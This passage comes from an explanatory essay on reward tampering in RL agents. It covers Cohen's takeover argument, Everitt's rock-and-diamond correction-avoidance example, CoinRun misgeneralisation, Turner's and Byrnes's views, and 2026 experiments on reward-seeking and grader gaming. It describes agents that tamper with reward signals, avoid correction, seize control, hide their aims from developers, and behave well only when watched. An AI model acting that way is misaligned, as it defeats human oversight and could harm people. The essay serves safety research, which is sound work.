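| Initial probability of the camera model | Steps the agent must plan ahead for the test to pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 149 |
| One in a billion | About 1.5 billion |

People would take the paper down, so an agent that wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible has a reason to stop them, and to guard the camera against anything else that might damage it. It never has enough protection, because more energy can always reduce the risk a little further, say from one in a million to one in ten million. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people without the energy they need to survive.

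The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Agents for narrow tasks, which may not need any |
| It plans rationally and tests hypotheses when this is worthwhile | Agents designed to avoid anything untried |
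| It does not start with a huge bias towards the box model | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about the computer it runs on |
| Testing costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some way of taking control | An agent in a sealed room |
| It would beat people in a contest over its reward | Cohen thinks this one is fairly clear |

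Cohen considers the outcome likely in practice, but he also works on agents that break these assumptions, and each design has a drawback. In one, the person who gives the rewards is in a sealed room, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might still manipulate that person, but it would gain nothing from affecting the world outside. Everyone else would benefit only from what that person had understood. Another design is a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. Because killing everyone would be unprecedented, pessimism discourages the agent from doing it, but presumably also from making the unfamiliar discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for.

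The third assumption seems the most open to challenge, because designers might be able to bias an agent towards the box model. One of the podcast's hosts suggested occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent has to receive that message somehow, perhaps through a button. It could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody presses the button. Such examples make the camera model more complicated, which may help, but they never prove it wrong.

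### Removing the reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for agent designs that give the agent no reason to tamper with its reward, however capable it becomes. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with its inputs, such as the camera's view. Neither category covers the CoastRunners boat, which did not alter its score counter. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that a better-specified reward can fix behaviour like the boat's, but that preventing tampering requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

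In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

People want diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1, but the two values start swapped. A user will correct them if the agent comes by. The agent can also switch either value between −1 and 1 by stepping on a tile. With one diamond and two rocks, an agent that keeps the corrected values can earn at most 1 per step, while an agent that sets both to 1 can earn 3.

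| What the agent tries to maximise | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything |
| Its current reward function, taking later changes into account | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| What the user wants, with the correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
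| The function the user would have given it if it had just gone to the user and waited | Collects diamonds |

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing by changing that function. But if the function rewards collecting rocks, and the agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting them, it has a reason to avoid correction. An agent that plans as if its reward function won't change doesn't have that reason, but it also won't protect the function from accidental changes.

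Learning what the user wants has other drawbacks. The designer must specify how the user's corrections relate to the user's wishes, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. The agent might also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user. An agent that works out what the user would have said in other circumstances may ignore something the user actually said. Both approaches can require a lot of computation.

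One proposal for dealing with input tampering is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its latest observation. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, it still knows that the diamond is not there, so it earns nothing. In Cohen's example, the reward would depend on what the agent believes the box displays. Someone would have to find that belief inside the agent and interpret it correctly. Otherwise, the agent could seek out beliefs that the reward function misreads.

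These designs are an advance because they make clear which incentive each one removes. But their guarantees depend on assumptions, including that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if, for instance, an agent could change its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to turn the designs into practical algorithms and how to specify a good reward.

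### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Reaching the coin in these levels always meant going right, so the agent's rewards were consistent with it learning either to pursue the coin or to go right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain the small difference, so it was probably collecting coins only when they were in its way.

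Langosco and colleagues' agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. The actual agent went through and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. The two parts had learned different things from the same reward, and neither had learned to value the coin.

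Other agents learned other substitutes. One received a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

More varied training helps. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with them spread over just the last fifth. Armstrong and colleagues tried a method developed by the company Aligned AI that gave the agent no rewards on the new levels. The method compared unlabelled images from those levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a person picked the coin and the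 agent trained further, it collected 71.70 percent of the coins. This is a clear improvement, but it falls well short of the solution claimed in the paper's subtitle, and the method is proprietary.

Varying the training environment cannot solve the camera problem as it can the coin problem. When designers move the coin, the reward moves with it, so the agent can learn that the reward depends on the coin. But when the camera image doesn't match the actual state of the box, the reward is based on the image. An agent that sees many such mismatches will correctly learn to associate reward with the image rather than the box.

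Cohen thinks that mistakes like the CoinRun agent's will limit how capable an agent can become. A rational agent would go right, notice that no reward came, and try the coin. The CoinRun agent could not do this because it had stopped learning by then. Silver and Sutton want agents that never stop learning. Continued learning should make agents better at correcting such mistakes, but it also gives them more chances to discover the camera.

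### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) challenges the idea that trained agents will want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to prefer reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He does not expect training to produce such agents.

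His reason is what the number does during training. In simplified form, after each action the training program makes this adjustment:

change to the network = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely.

The reward controls how strongly the training program reinforces an action, but the network doesn't have to observe or represent the reward. In CoinRun, training strengthened whatever processes inside the network had led to the coin, and "go right" was enough to reach it. On this view, reward shapes an agent's habits and goals, but the agent need not pursue reward itself.

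The equation also implies that training cannot reinforce tampering until the agent tampers. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance in each training episode of stumbling on a way to set its own reward to the maximum. Over 10,000 episodes, it has about a 1 percent chance of doing so. Over 10 million episodes, it is almost certain to, and the update that follows could be very large. Turner's argument is therefore strongest where tampering is hard to find by accident. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that what a model finally learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first.

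Turner added in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that the boat in the lagoon is a poor analogy for an AI that decides to pursue its own reward signal. Training directly reinforced the boat for going in circles, whereas people who worry about such an AI expect it to adopt its aim without ever being reinforced for it. He also wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally sought to maximise reward.

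In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his original essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. Some agents choose actions by predicting reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such planners, has a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with a number around 10 quadrillion. Moving to that tile is, almost by definition, rational for an agent built to maximise predicted reward. Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan with a learned model of the world, so Turner's essay offers little reassurance about them. Even a model-free method could train a network that learns to plan internally.

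Cohen replies that a capable general agent has to learn new goals as it goes. An agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, can do well only if it treats something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then interfere with that observation. Whether we say it "wants reward" is mostly a matter of wording. This is a good answer for agents that have to work out their task from feedback, but it doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, which had only one task.

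The podcast's hosts also pointed out that evolution selects for reproduction, yet most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and learns only from lives people actually live, so it has not had time to adapt anyone to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in situations that had never happened. Turner regards the human brain as the best argument against his own view, since brains learn by reinforcement and people often care about something close to their reward.

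### People who avoid a drug

In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes uses the brain to show that an agent's goals can differ from its reward. He points out that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward function would favour taking it. People choose between plans using what Byrnes calls a value function, a learned sense of which plans are good. Learning keeps the value function close to the reward function in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. Some people even change the reward to suit their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

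Everitt and colleagues describe a famous experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. The rats kept pressing it and even forgot to eat and sleep. The people in Byrnes's example instead avoid the drug. One difference is that they haven't tried it, while the rats had already felt the stimulation. Both outcomes fit Turner's account, in which reward changes an agent only after it arrives.

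Byrnes does not find this reassuring. Avoiding the drug looks wise to us because we see it from the agent's side, but to a designer, someone who takes disulfiram is an agent that has edited its reward function to protect a goal the designer did not choose. The agent that avoids the user to keep collecting rocks has a similar motive. Rewards correct the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite the reward function.

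de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle about people in slides from 2026. Whatever serves as reward in us should be simple enough to match the brain's innate signals, but it should also be something we try to achieve. If Byrnes is right, these may be two different things.

### Tests of reward-seeking

Some recent experiments show agents learning to tamper when they can. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received reward for relieving simulated needs, up to a total cap. In both tasks, they ended up relieving their needs without solving the task, even though solving it was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked. Capping the reward therefore did not prevent tampering, but the agents also failed to maximise their reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four games with hidden loopholes, one of which involved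 reward tampering, and the models often learned to exploit them.

In both studies, training could reinforce the exploit directly, as it did with the boat. It is harder to find out whether a model has learned to pursue the grader's approval, because such a model behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards that task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train copies of the model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compare how the copies behave. In one test, one set of documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and the other said it rewarded honesty. A version from earlier in the model's training prioritized completing the task 40 percent of the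 time after the "completion" documents and 24 percent after the "honesty" ones. A later version was far more sensitive to the documents, and prioritized completion only 9 percent of the time after the "honesty" ones. It often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning.

The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. Further training to exploit faulty rewards raised the model's average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percent. This result is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model act on its beliefs about reward, and it counts against Turner's expectation. It does not show that the models would give up everything else for reward or try to take control of the grader.

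*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest why this might become more common. In the model, an AI can succeed in each training environment either by reasoning about what will earn reward or by using a skill specific to that environment. Training makes the approach that earns more reward more frequent, and the AI gets better at each approach with use. Part of this learning carries over to similar environments.

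Suppose an AI trains on 50 kinds of programming task. A trick that works for one kind is reinforced mainly by that kind, but all 50 can reinforce the habit of asking what the checker will accept. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do, it becomes dominant given enough environments. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability increases the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

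This creates a dilemma for designers, because varied training also stopped the CoinRun agent from ignoring the coin. But the model assumes much of what it would need to show. It sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help an AI that reasons about reward. The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. A commenter adds that reasoning about reward uses resources, so if it depends on specific skills anyway, an AI might do better by just improving those skills.

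Even when a model reasons about reward, its aim can be unclear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that wants a high reward in the current episode from one that wants developers to select it for use, even if this means giving up reward. Both would try to score well in most training, but only the second has a lasting reason to hide its aims from developers. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, who had worked on the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, recalls that many people who heard how the model reasoned after its capabilities training thought it was the first kind. The commenter thinks the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is".

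### Signals from the environment

If Cohen is right, it matters little whether a reward comes from a programmer or from the world. A fitness agent's reward might depend on its user's heart, but the agent receives the heart rate reading through a watch, which has the same role as the camera. Designers would still have to limit how far ahead the agent plans, limit what it can do, or change how it evaluates its plans.

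On Turner's account, the origin of the signal matters less than what the agent does while it is learning. A fitness agent that never finds a way to fake the readings could become a good adviser even though its reward has a loophole. An agent could also learn the wrong lesson from a perfect signal. If all its early users got fitter by walking in the evening, it might recommend evening walks to someone who works nights, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right.

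Byrnes's example suggests that feedback from users may come too late to correct a reward, because the agent may already be protecting the goals it has learned. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that an agent which cares about its grade will readily follow a corrected reward, but it will also follow a mistaken one and may behave well only where it believes someone is measuring.

Selection by survival, unlike reward training, does not have to give the agent a numerical reward. A wild rat that stimulated its own brain instead of eating would starve and leave no offspring, so selection works against that kind of tampering. Ackley and Littman's creatures were under the same pressure, since a creature that felt well fed while its energy ran out would still die. But this pressure selects only against behavior that threatens survival, so it would not eliminate an agent that kept itself alive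 by deceiving people.
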